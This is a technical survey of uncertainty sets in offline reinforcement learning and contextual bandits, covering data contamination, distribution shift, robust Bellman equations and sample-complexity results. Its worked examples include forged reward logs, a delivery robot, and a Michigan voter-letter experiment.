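# Uncertainty sets over training data in reinforcement learning

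## What can be wrong with the data, and what an uncertainty set does about it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a robot's controller or a program that suggests treatments, starts in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state, where it acts again. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, and the goal is to find a policy with a high value.

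Agents often learn by trial and error, but in some settings their errors could kill people. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and driving as examples. Records of what doctors and drivers did are plentiful, but it is dangerous to let an untested program experiment on patients or in traffic. Offline reinforcement learning therefore uses a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the environment. Each record has four parts, written (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suboptimality measures the learner's performance as the value of a comparison policy minus the value of the learned policy, both in the clean environment. The comparison policy need not be the best one possible.

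An offline agent learns only from recorded data, so faults in the data can carry over to its policy. Some records may be false, perhaps because someone wanted the agent to learn a particular bad behavior. Or the records may all be true but describe a world that has since changed. One response is to define a set of distributions that could underlie the data or that the agent could face later, and choose the policy that does best in the worst case over that set. Whether this helps depends on which fault the data have and, if some records are false, on the direction in which they bias what the agent learns.

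### From the clean distribution to deployment

A distribution, here, assigns a probability to every record that could occur. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, describe the life of a dataset as a chain of four of them:

clean distribution P₀ → contaminated distribution P_train → finite sample P̂ → deployment distribution P_test

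The clean distribution P₀ is the one the data would have come from without tampering. Contamination, also called corruption, changes P₀ into P_train by replacing or adding records, and ε is the fraction of records affected. Contamination by an adversary who aims to change the learned policy is called poisoning. The learner sees only N records drawn from P_train, and the empirical distribution P̂ puts weight 1/N on each. The learned policy is then deployed under P_test.

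A program trained on a hospital's treatment log can face three problems. Contamination is the gap between the clean distribution P₀ and P_train, which arises if somebody has altered outcomes in the log. Sampling error is the gap between P_train and P̂, which arises because the log holds only five hundred patients. Distribution shift is the gap between P₀ and P_test, which arises if, for instance, the program will run in a second hospital where the patients are older. Shift is measured from P₀, so forged entries in the log don't affect it, and there is no shift if the second hospital is just like the first.

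Of these problems, more data reduces only sampling error. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, put this error on the order of 1/√n for n records, so four times as much data halves it. The effect of adversarial corruption typically remains. If one record in ten is false, a larger log with the same rate of corruption has the same problem. A longer log from the first hospital also provides little information about the second.

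The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) adds a separate problem, attacks that slightly alter individual inputs to a trained model. These can occur even when nothing is wrong with P₀ or the training data.

Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, even when the records are true and the environment doesn't change, because a new policy takes the agent to states that the old one seldom visited. Coverage is how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Where coverage is thin, the estimate depends on a few records, whether true or false. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means that the learner chooses by a lower estimate of value, reduced where the data are thin or untrustworthy. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, the learner estimates the value of each action with a regression that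 tolerates some false records, and may then subtract an amount Γ(s, a) before comparing actions. This subtraction is a small worst-case calculation, because if the learner knows only that the true value lies within Γ of the estimate, the lowest possible value is the estimate minus Γ.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

An uncertainty set is the collection of distributions against which the learner judges a policy in the worst case. (Much of the literature says "ambiguity set".) Distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, is the general method of choosing the decision with the best worst-case expected result over such a set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and the variance of demand. For a policy π and an uncertainty set U, the rule reads:

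choose π to maximize the minimum, over all Q in U, of the value of π under Q

Statisticians usually work with losses, so their formulas minimize a maximum instead. The problem is the same with the sign reversed, but the reversal is easy to lose track of and matters below.

Most modern sets have a centre, typically the empirical distribution, and a radius that limits how far members can be from it. If the radius is zero, the learner uses the centre as it is. An uncertainty set over the data contains possible distributions of training records or tasks, whereas a dynamics uncertainty set covers only the environment's transition probabilities and leads to robust Bellman equations.

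Five constructions recur. In the table P is the starting distribution and Q is another distribution.

| Name | Definition | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination mixture | (1 − ε)P + εQ, for any Q | A fraction ε of arbitrary records comes in; the others keep their proportions |
| Strong contamination | An adversary inspects N clean records and replaces up to εN of them | Chosen true records vanish and arbitrary false ones take their place |
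| Total variation ball | All Q that differ from P by at most ε in the probability of any event | A fraction ε of the probability moves anywhere |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball | All Q for which the average of log(Q/P), taken under Q, is at most r | Existing records gain or lose weight; no new ones appear |
| Wasserstein ball | All Q that P can reach at an average moving cost of at most ρ | Many records move a little, or a few move far |

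The statistician Peter Huber introduced the mixture in 1964. Blanchet, Li and colleagues point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) that its adversary can add to the population but not subtract from it. In the strong model, the adversary can do both after seeing the sample. Zhang and colleagues apply that model to offline reinforcement learning, where the adversary may change any part of a record (the state, action, reward or next state).

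The Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can be reached from the centre P by moving probability, where a move counts for more the farther it goes and ρ limits the total. If every move counts the same regardless of distance, this becomes the total variation ball. The KL divergence is not symmetric, so the KL ball depends on which distribution the average is taken under. If it is taken under P instead of the candidate distribution Q, the ball includes distributions that give weight to records nobody has observed. Chan and colleagues show that, for any single point, a ball of radius r then contains a distribution that puts a share 1 − e^(−r) of its weight on that point.

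None of these definitions specifies which distribution is at the centre of the set. The mixture centred on the clean distribution P₀ describes what an adversary can produce. The learner starts with the contaminated distribution P_train and needs a set around it that contains P₀. If P_train = (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, then removing εQ from P_train and rescaling the rest gives P₀. The set that is sure to contain P₀ therefore consists of all distributions that can be obtained from P_train by deleting a fraction ε of its mass and rescaling what remains.

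*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) compares the worst cases. For the mixture, the worst expected loss is (1 − ε) times the ordinary mean plus ε times the largest possible loss. For the reversed mixture, it is the mean loss after deleting the ε fraction of records with the lowest losses, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The total variation ball allows both changes at once, so its worst case is (1 − ε) times the CVaR plus ε times the largest possible loss. If losses have no upper limit, the mixture and the total variation ball both give an infinite worst case for any ε above zero, which makes them useless. The paper fixes this by confining the added records to a bounded region that holds most of the data. The problem does not arise when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

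The radius must match the kind of error it covers. It can shrink for sampling error as records accumulate, but not for contamination, because ε stays the same. Chan and colleagues study a set with two separate radii. The first allows a KL step from the sample to a possible P_train, and the second allows a total variation step of size ε from there to a possible clean distribution P₀. They prove that this is the smallest set, in a precise asymptotic sense, that still contains the clean distribution with the required reliability. So if worst-case decisions based on it are too cautious, a different shape of set won't help without stronger assumptions about the clean distribution.

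### Before the decision and after it

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish two games by when the problem arises. In distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the learner gets uncorrupted data and commits to a decision. An adversary, or simply the world, then determines which distribution in the uncertainty set the learner faces at deployment. Because the learner cannot revise its decision, it makes sense to prepare for the worst distribution in the set.

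With contamination, the order is reversed. The adversary corrupts the data first, then the learner makes a decision from the corrupted data, and that decision is evaluated on the clean distribution. The learner's task is to work out what the data looked like before the corruption. Blanchet and colleagues describe the typical procedure as a double minimization, which considers all repairs of the dataset within a given budget and chooses the parameter and repair that together fit best. This is optimistic because the learner assumes the most favourable repair. The simplest form is trimming, which removes or down-weights records that look like outliers, before or during learning. Some such step is needed because a single false record can move the plain mean any distance.

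The term "distributional robustness" is confusing here. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, and today's DRO does nearly the opposite. Chan and colleagues observe that DRO tends to emphasize the records with large losses, which robust statistics tries to suppress. Li and colleagues go further and call the CVaR form of DRO the opposite of robust estimation with contaminated data. They handle contamination and shift together, but with a separate tool for each.

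*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) tests a method built for distribution shift on contaminated data. In a regression experiment, an adversary replaced a fifth of the training samples with extreme outliers. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO hardly improved as the sample grew, because its uncertainty set stayed centred on the contaminated data and each new batch contained its own share of outliers. A variant designed to discount outliers did reasonably well in low dimension and less well in high dimension. It was weakest against moderate outliers, which were large enough to do harm but not extreme enough to be easily detected. The experiment did not involve choosing a policy, but the mechanism is not specific to regression.

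### Ten logged rewards

A small example shows how the choice of method affects a decision. There is one state with two actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner knows that action B always gives a reward of 0.445. For action A, it has ten logged rewards, one of which an adversary planted, so ε is one tenth.

In case 1, the log of A contains nine rewards of 0.4 and a planted reward of 1.0. The clean value of A is 0.4, so B is the right choice. In case 2, the log contains nine rewards of 0.5 and a planted reward of 0. The clean value of A is 0.5, so A is the right choice.

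| Rule for estimating A | Case 1 (B is right) | Case 2 (A is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.46, picks A: wrong | 0.45, picks A: right |
| Discard the best tenth (worst-case reweighting) | 0.40, picks B: right | 0.444, picks B: wrong |
| Discard one record at each end (trimming) | 0.40, picks B: right | 0.50, picks A: right |

The middle row shows DRO over the reversed mixture. The worst case deletes the record with the lowest loss, which is the one with the highest reward. In case 1 that record happens to be the forged one. In case 2 it is a genuine 0.5, so the forged 0 stays in and its weight rises from a tenth to a ninth. Worst-case reweighting therefore guards against bad actions whose rewards have been inflated, but it can reject a good action if someone has forged low rewards for it.

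The uncertainty set contains the clean distribution in both cases, so it gives a correct lower bound on the value of A. The bound is 0.40 when the true value is 0.4, and 0.444 when it is 0.5. But a correct lower bound can still lead to the wrong action. In case 2 the learner loses 0.055 per decision, more than the 0.045 that a learner using the plain mean loses in case 1.

No single radius gives the right choice in both cases for a Wasserstein ball that measures a change in reward by the distance the reward moves. The worst case in such a ball lowers the mean by exactly ρ for any data, until rewards reach zero. Choosing B in case 1 requires ρ above 0.015, while choosing A in case 2 requires ρ below 0.005. The KL ball has the same defect, since r must be above about 0.0038 in case 1 and below about 0.0005 in case 2. With the reversed mixture, a learner who discards only the best twentieth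 values A at 0.432 in case 1 and 0.447 in case 2, and chooses correctly both times. However, that set is too small to contain the clean distribution, and the success is luck. If B's reward were 0.42, the same rule would choose A in case 1, where A is worth 0.4.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026), which is about predicting the time until an event, repeats the standard warning that DRO with sets built on divergences such as KL is vulnerable to outliers, because it gains robustness by giving more weight to samples with high loss. This is right for prediction, where the loss measures misfit and a false record usually fits badly. Suppose the learner in the example first estimates the pay of A by least squares, with the same one-tenth deletion chosen to make the squared error as large as possible. In both cases the deletion removes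 one of the nine true records, and the resulting estimates, 0.467 and 0.444, lead to the wrong action. If the deletion is chosen to make the squared error as small as possible, it removes the forgery, and the estimates are 0.40 and 0.50. When the loss is simply the negative of the reward, as in the table, a record with an inflated reward has *low* loss, and the worst case removes it. Whether the warning holds for policy choice therefore depends on whether the forgery raises or lowers the reward.

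Trimming does best in the table, partly because all the true rewards of A were equal, which made the forgery stand out. Suppose instead that nobody has touched the log in case 1, and that A is a gamble that pays 1.0 one time in ten and 0.4 otherwise. The ten numbers are the same, but A is now worth 0.46 and is the right choice, and trimming and worst-case reweighting both reject it. Zhang and colleagues use a pair of worlds like this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. One action looks better than another, either because it is better or because an adversary made it look better, and a learner that believes either explanation loses in the world where the other is true. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from statistics. Removing outliers requires assuming that the clean distribution does not produce such records by itself.

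## Sets around the estimated dynamics

The ten logged rewards came from a problem with one state, so transitions didn't matter. Most problems have many states, and standard robust reinforcement learning treats the transitions between them as uncertain. It usually keeps the rewards fixed and judges a policy by its worst-case performance over a dynamics uncertainty set. Researchers call this model a robust Markov decision process.

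### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action fix the probability p(s′) of each next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The Bellman equation splits the value Q(s, a) of an action into the immediate reward and γ times the average value of the next state. The robust version replaces that average with the lowest average that the set allows:

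Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)

Here P(s, a) is the set of candidate distributions for the next state, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. An algorithm can start with all values at zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to a unique solution.

The equation gives each state-action pair its own set, and the full set contains every combination of their members. This independence assumption, called rectangularity, lets the algorithm find the worst case for each pair separately. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that without some such structure the problem can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. However, rectangularity also makes the algorithm more cautious.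 Suppose a robot's designers don't know how slippery a floor is. The worst case may be a slippery floor in one corridor and a sticky floor in the next, and a rectangular set allows both at once, although there is only one floor.

### A contamination set for transitions

Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, build P(s, a) from Huber's mixture. The centre is the nominal distribution p, meaning the one that generates the learner's data, and the set contains every (1 − R)p + Rq, where q can be any distribution over next states. The worst q puts all its weight on the state with the lowest value, so the minimum has a simple form:

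(1 − R) · Σ p(s′)V(s′) + R · min over all states s of V(s)

Wang and Zou work with costs, so their formula has a maximum in place of the minimum. The learner doesn't need to estimate p, because after each step it can use the value of the state it has just reached in place of the nominal average. Wang and Zou prove that this robust form of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, needs only a constant factor more samples than the ordinary form. They also note that the contamination set lies inside the total variation ball of radius R. The ball is therefore the more cautious choice, although they conclude the opposite.

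A delivery robot moves in a world with three states: a fork in the road, a depot and a canal. Reaching the depot gives a reward of 1, falling into the canal gives 0, and both end the episode. At the fork, the robot has three actions. It can take the towpath, which leads to the depot with probability 0.9 and into the canal with probability 0.1. It can take the bridge, which always leads to the depot but has a toll of 0.12. It can also hand over its parcel at the fork for a certain reward of 0.75. There is no discounting.

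| Action at the fork | Nominal dynamics | Contamination set, R = 0.2 | KL ball, r = 0.045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towpath | **0.90** | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.88 | 0.68 | **0.88** |
| Hand over the parcel | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 |

The towpath is best under the nominal dynamics. The contamination set lowers its value to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the robot hands over the parcel instead. The set lowers the bridge's value by 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the towpath, even though the robot never falls from the bridge. The danger of falling into the canal is therefore not why the robust policy avoids the towpath. If the robot could not hand over the parcel, it would take the towpath for any value of R.

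The second term, R times the lowest value, is the same for every action, so it cannot favour one over another. Only the factor 1 − R affects the ranking, by shrinking later rewards and costs relative to immediate ones. If R is the same for every state-action pair, the robust policy is exactly the optimal policy under the nominal dynamics with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. For γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) drops from 100 steps to about nine, which makes the agent more short-sighted but does not necessarily make it more careful.

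A KL ball around the observed frequencies gives no probability to outcomes missing from the log. A radius of 0.045 therefore roughly doubles the worst-case chance of ending up in the canal on the towpath, but leaves that chance at zero on the bridge. This is reasonable if the log holds thousands of dry bridge crossings, but the chance would also be zero if it held only three.

### Radii that depend on the number of records

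Panaganti and colleagues let the radius depend on N(s, a), the number of records for the pair. For a total variation ball around the observed frequencies, with S states and A actions, they set it to

ρ(s, a) = the smaller of 1 and √( max{S, 2 log(2SA/δ)} / N(s, a) )

With this radius, the true dynamics lie in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. When they do, the worst-case value of a policy is a lower bound on its true value, so robustness here amounts to pessimism where data are scarce. In a world with 16 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair with 16 records or fewer gets a radius of 1, so the set contains every distribution. With 1,600 records the radius is 0.1. For the KL ball, the method first adds one imaginary record for each possible next state. After three dry crossings of the bridge, the estimated chance of ending up in the canal would be one in six.

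The problem is incomplete data coverage, which Panaganti and colleagues call distribution shift even though the environment does not change. Their guarantee requires only that the data cover what the optimal policy would do. They measure this coverage with a coefficient C, the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. Many earlier analyses needed a bound on this ratio for every policy.

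The proof gives no statistical reason to prefer the set to a subtracted penalty, because its bound on suboptimality is worse than that of the best penalty method by a factor of about √(S/(1 − γ)). Panaganti and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would improve the bound. They tested their algorithm on FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. With data drawn equally from optimal and random play, plain planning with the estimated dynamics failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 100,000 samples, while the robust algorithm found the optimal one with about 4,000. The robust algorithm beat one penalty method and did slightly worse than another. When coverage was even, with the same number of records for every state-action pair, plain planning also succeeded and needed fewer samples than the robust algorithm.

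### One set for thin data and a changed environment

The environment may also change after data collection. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2022) uses a KL ball of radius σ to account for this change and subtracts a separate penalty from the value to account for limited data. The penalty is harder to calculate than in ordinary offline learning because the worst-case value is not a linear function of the estimated probabilities.

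*A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Wang, Sun and Zou, NeurIPS 2024) uses an uncertainty set with radius R + κ(s, a). R covers the difference between the environment that produced the data and the one where the policy will be used. It is the same for every state-action pair, and domain experts have to supply it. κ(s, a) covers the error from limited data and shrinks as records of the pair accumulate.

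They give two choices of κ for the total variation ball. The first shrinks as 1/√N(s, a) and is large enough for the constructed set to contain the whole target set, which is the ball of radius R around the true nominal dynamics. The second shrinks as 1/N(s, a). It soon becomes too small to ensure containment, but it gives a better guarantee unless some state-action pairs are very rare in the data. Its proof directly bounds how far the estimated value can exceed the true worst-case value. The smaller set is therefore backed by a theorem, unlike the set in the ten-rewards example, which was too small to contain the clean distribution and succeeded by luck. The theorem assumes that all the records are genuine.

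The next table gives the number of records that suffice for a suboptimality of at most η, omitting constants, logarithms and fixed minimum sample sizes. P is the smallest positive transition probability, and μ is the smallest positive share of the data for any pair.

| Source and set | Allowance for thin data | Value judged | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues, total variation | Radius | In the data's environment | S²C / ((1 − γ)⁴η²) |
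| Shi and Chi, KL | Penalty | Worst case in the set | SC / (P(1 − γ)⁴σ²η²) |
| Wang and colleagues, total variation | Radius | Worst case in the set | SC / ((1 − γ)³η²) × min{S/(1 − γ), 1/μ} |
| Wang and colleagues, KL | Radius | Worst case in the set | SC / (P(1 − γ)⁴η²) |

The coefficient C means different things in different rows. Shi and Chi, and Wang and colleagues, require the data to cover the pairs that the comparison policy would visit under any dynamics in the target set. A larger R admits more dynamics, so it can only make this requirement stricter. C is infinite and the guarantee is empty if the changed environment could send a patient into a state that the first hospital never recorded, and the comparison policy would then have to treat that patient.

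Shi and Chi also prove lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs. When σ is at most of order 1 − γ, learning a robust policy is at least as hard as learning an ordinary one. The effect of a larger set depends on its shape. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares two shapes for a learner that can draw equally many samples from every state-action pair. With a total variation ball whose radius σ is greater than 1 − γ, the learner needs fewer samples than in the ordinary problem, by a factor of about σ/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it needs about a tenth as many. With a ball based on the χ² divergence, which averages squared relative differences in probability, the learner never needs fewer samples than in the ordinary problem and can need many more.

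Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how errors in the centre affect the worst case. A total variation ball has much the same shape wherever its centre is, so an error in the centre shifts the worst case by a similar amount. The shape of a χ² ball depends on its centre, so a small error there can change the worst case a great deal. Their analysis concerns sampling error, but the same sensitivity would presumably apply to an error planted deliberately.

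### Data from several imperfect sources

All of these methods assume that one environment produced the log. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. The learner has data from several sources, such as different hospitals, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. No source has to match the target task, but the paper assumes that the sources are drawn independently at random and that their transition probabilities and rewards equal the target's on average.

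The learner estimates rewards and transitions for each source, averages them, and subtracts a penalty with two parts. The first part shrinks as records accumulate within the sources. The second shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sources that have any record of the state-action pair. Shi and colleagues prove that something like the second part is unavoidable. For episodes of H steps and a suboptimality of η, the number of useful sources must be at least of order H²/η², even with unlimited data from each source.

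Coverage becomes easier because different sources can cover different parts of the optimal policy's path. However, the lower bound concerns the number of sources for each part, so a hospital with the only record of some treatment is still just one source for it.

This is a step towards uncertainty about where data came from, since it models error per source. It offers little protection against a dishonest source, because the proof assumes that the deviations cancel out on average, and a poisoner would bias the data in one direction. The averaging even helps a poisoner, because every source with at least one record of a pair has equal weight in the estimate for that pair. A source with one forged record therefore counts as much as a hospital with thousands of true ones. The first part of the penalty grows when a source has few records, but a forger can avoid this by supplying more.

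### Ensembles in place of an explicit set

Large problems have too many states to count visits to each one. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, March 2026) approximates the set with an ensemble of neural networks, all trained on the same data to predict the next state and reward. At each update the algorithm uses whichever network gives the lowest value and keeps the new policy close to the last one. The worst-case value is close to the ordinary estimate where data are plentiful, because the networks tend to agree there, and it falls where data are thin and the networks disagree.

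Lin and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets of simulated walking and running robots from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Their method averaged 89.1 over four random seeds, against 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, and scored higher than PMDB on 11 of the 18 datasets. The small lead in the average comes entirely from one dataset (Walker2d medium-replay, 96.4 against 79.9), and most of the other methods' scores come from the original papers rather than from new runs.

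The ablation is better evidence that using the worst network helps. When Lin and colleagues replaced it with a randomly chosen one, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1.2% to 71.9%, and became more variable. They note that rectangular sets can be too cautious in high-dimensional problems, but their own algorithm picks the worst network again at each update, so it can also combine worst cases that no single network predicts.

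### False rewards, new starting states and a poisoned centre

A dynamics uncertainty set does not protect against false rewards. Panaganti and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function, though they point out that similar sets could cover rewards. Wang and colleagues use the average of the recorded rewards without adjustment. In the first case of the ten logged rewards, where a forged 1.0 made action A look better than B, the next state is the same whatever the agent does. A's estimated immediate reward is therefore 0.46 under every dynamics set, whatever its radius, and the learner still wrongly chooses A.

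The sets also don't vary the distribution of starting states. This matters less in a small problem, because the solution of the robust Bellman equation is the best robust policy from every starting state at once. But the guarantees average over the old starting states, and C measures coverage only of what a policy would visit from those. If the second hospital admits mostly patients over eighty and the log has few of them, a small C for the first hospital doesn't imply good coverage at the second. The starting distribution also matters when a policy is too simple to treat each kind of patient differently, because the best compromise depends on which patients arrive. A one-step decision has no later transitions to vary, so a ball around whole logged records is the more natural choice.

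The third gap is that the set is centred on the estimated dynamics, which are wrong if the log is poisoned. Suppose an adversary has changed the outcome from canal to depot in a tenth of the towpath records. The estimate is then off by 0.1 in total variation, apart from sampling error. For the robot's world, with δ = 0.05, the formula of Panaganti and colleagues gives a radius of 0.17 after 400 records, so the set may still contain the true dynamics. After about 1,200 records the radius falls below 0.1, and as the log grows further the set almost certainly excludes them.

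When the adversary can add records to the log, the forgeries shrink the uncertainty set as well as moving its centre. With 20 genuine records, the towpath has a radius of 0.77, and almost any alternative looks better in the worst case. Adding 400 forged records reduces the radius to 0.17. This removes the pessimism that would have kept the robot off the towpath, so here the data-dependent set does worse than one with a fixed large radius. An ensemble has the same weakness, since networks trained on the same forged records will tend to agree about them. A larger radius can restore protection if the learner can convert the corrupted fraction of the whole log into a bound for each state-action pair.

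## Balls around logged decisions

Contextual bandits are one-step decision problems. An uncertainty set for them has to cover the situations the agent will meet and the rewards it will earn there. For example, a hospital's program receives a patient's age and test results (the context X), picks a treatment (the action A) and records how the patient fared (the reward Y). An offline learner has n of these triples but no record of how another treatment would have worked for the same patient.

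### One ball over contexts and rewards

Two things can change between the log and deployment. In context shift, also called covariate shift, the mix of contexts changes, for example because the second hospital's patients are older. In concept drift, the same treatment works differently for the same kind of patient, perhaps because of an unrecorded factor such as diet. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) allows for both with a single KL ball of radius r around the joint distribution of the context and the rewards of all actions.

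The log shows only the reward of the action taken, so the learner has to correct for the logging policy, the rule that chose the recorded actions. Suppose that rule gave a treatment to a quarter of patients of a given type. Each treated patient's record then stands for four patients of that type. In general, a record has weight 1/π₀(A|X) if the new policy would take the same action and zero if not, where π₀(A|X) is the probability that the logging policy takes action A in context X. The weighted average of the rewards estimates the new policy's value. The learner has to know these probabilities, and none of them can be too close to zero.

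Finding the worst case looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but convex duality reduces it to a search over one number, α:

worst-case value = max over α ≥ 0 of { −α log E[exp(−Y/α)] − αr }

Y is the reward under the new policy, and E is the average under the distribution at the centre of the ball. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(−Y/α), which is largest for the lowest rewards. A small α puts nearly all the weight on the worst outcomes, and a very large α leaves the central distribution almost unchanged. To estimate the formula from a log, the learner replaces E[exp(−Y/α)] with a weighted average over the records, divided by the average weight for stability. The result is concave in α, so Newton's method finds the maximum quickly.

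Suppose a safe action always pays 0.6, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The safe action is worth 0.6 at every radius, because a KL ball never adds outcomes that the centre lacks. For the risky action, the worst case lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to some q, at a KL distance of

q log(q/0.8) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.2)

At q = 0.6 this distance is about 0.105, so the robust choice switches to the safe action once r exceeds that value. The dual formula gives the same threshold. At r = 0.105 the best α is 1.02, the average of exp(−Y/α) is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the formula gives 1.02 × 0.693 − 1.02 × 0.105 = 0.60, which equals q.

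| Radius r | Safe action | Risky action, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Risky |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Risky |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Risky |
| 0.105 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Safe |

Blanchet, Si and colleagues learn a policy by alternating between two steps. They fix α and look for the policy that minimizes the weighted average of exp(−Y/α), then fix that policy and update α. If each step is exact, the estimated worst-case value never falls between rounds, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum.

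Their guarantee concerns robust regret, the gap between the best worst-case value in the policy class and the worst-case value of the learned policy. With high probability this gap is at most of order κ/√n, where κ measures how rich the policy class is. For a class of N policies, κ is at most √(log N). The bound gets worse as the smallest logging probability falls, but it does not depend on r. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order κ/√n. A small robust regret doesn't mean that r was well chosen, or that the policy will be close to the best one for the environment it ends up in. They considered measuring regret against that best policy, but rejected the idea because this regret would not go to zero even as the log grows.

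### Simulations and a Michigan election

In simulations, robust policies favored actions with steady rewards. Blanchet, Si and colleagues first simulated three actions whose rewards had standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With a radius of 0.2 and 5,000 records, the robust policy chose the steadiest action more often than the ordinary policy did, and the noisiest less often.

They then compared the robust policy with radius 0.2, an ordinary policy and POEM on a harder problem, averaging over 1,000 repetitions. POEM is an older method that penalizes policies whose estimated value is noisy. With 500 records, the worst-case values at radius 0.2 were 0.100 for the robust policy, 0.085 for the ordinary one and 0.062 for POEM. With 2,500 records, they were 0.117, 0.114 and 0.106. This comparison favours the robust policy, because its training maximizes the same quantity. For a more neutral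 comparison, they moved 100 test sets in random directions, each to a KL distance of 0.2, and took the lowest average reward among them. With 2,500 records, the robust policy scored 0.246, about one percent more than the ordinary policy's 0.244.

The real data came from an experiment before the August 2006 primary election in Michigan. Its organizers randomly assigned 180,002 voters to one of five actions: no letter, or one of four letters with increasing social pressure. The strongest letter listed the neighbours' voting records. The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus a cost between 0.30 and 0.38 that depended on the action. Blanchet, Si and colleagues held out each of 101 cities in turn, trained small decision trees on the other 100, and tested them on the held-out city.

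The ordinary trees averaged 0.039 across cities, and the robust trees did about as well. The robust trees did better in the bad cities. The 5th percentile was −0.110 for the ordinary trees, −0.079 for robust trees with a radius of 0.2, and −0.068 with a radius of 0.4. But the example tree shown for a radius of 0.4 assigned most voters no letter.

Part of this improvement may come from the way it was measured. The value of a policy in the left-out city is itself an importance-weighted estimate. The organizers sent no letter with probability 10/18 and each type of letter with probability 2/18, so a record without a letter has weight 1.8 and a record with one has weight 9. For rewards of similar size, the estimate therefore has about five times the variance for a policy that always mails a letter as for one that never does. In small cities, the letter policy will then get more extreme scores,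 both high and low. A tree that mails fewer letters would have a better 5th percentile even if it did no better in the bad cities.

One suggestion for choosing r is to measure past shifts. When Blanchet, Si and colleagues repeatedly split the cities at random into groups of 80% and 20%, about nine in ten of the estimated KL distances between the groups were below 0.2. Another suggestion is to decide how much worst-case value to give up for robustness, compared with r = 0, and take the largest radius within that limit. If the environment doesn't change, the actual loss is smaller than the limit, because the policy's value in the old environment is higher than its worst-case value.

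### Separate balls for contexts and rewards

A single radius can add protection against a change that is known not to happen. Suppose a clinic has to give all its patients the same treatment, and half of them are young and half old. Treatment C is worth 0.9 for the young and 0.3 for the old, and treatment D is worth 0.55 for everyone. C is better on average, at 0.60. In a joint ball, the worst case has a larger share of old patients, and from a radius of about 0.014 the learner chooses D. If the clinic's mix of patients is stable, this choice lowers the average value by 0.05 per patient and provides no useful protection.

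The KL distance between two joint distributions is the distance between their context distributions plus the average distance between their reward distributions given the context. A joint ball limits only this sum, so the worst case can use the whole radius to shift either the contexts or the rewards. In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues give each part its own radius. For every context and action, they compute the lowest average reward within the reward radius. These numbers don't depend on the policy, so the learner computes them once. The worst case for any policy is then the lowest average of these numbers over a second ball, around the distribution of contexts. In the clinic, a context radius of zero keeps C at 0.60.

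*Factored DRO* guarantees an error of order √(log n / n), slightly worse than 1/√n, when the number of contexts is finite. When contexts are continuous, the log may hold only one record of each, so the practical algorithm, which lacks this guarantee, trains a model to predict the first five moments of the reward and combines them in a Taylor series for exp(−Y/α).

Mu and colleagues also found that the joint ball can fail to change anything. If every reward is 0 or 1 and a policy succeeds with probability m, then

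E[exp(−Y/α)] = 1 − m(1 − exp(−1/α))

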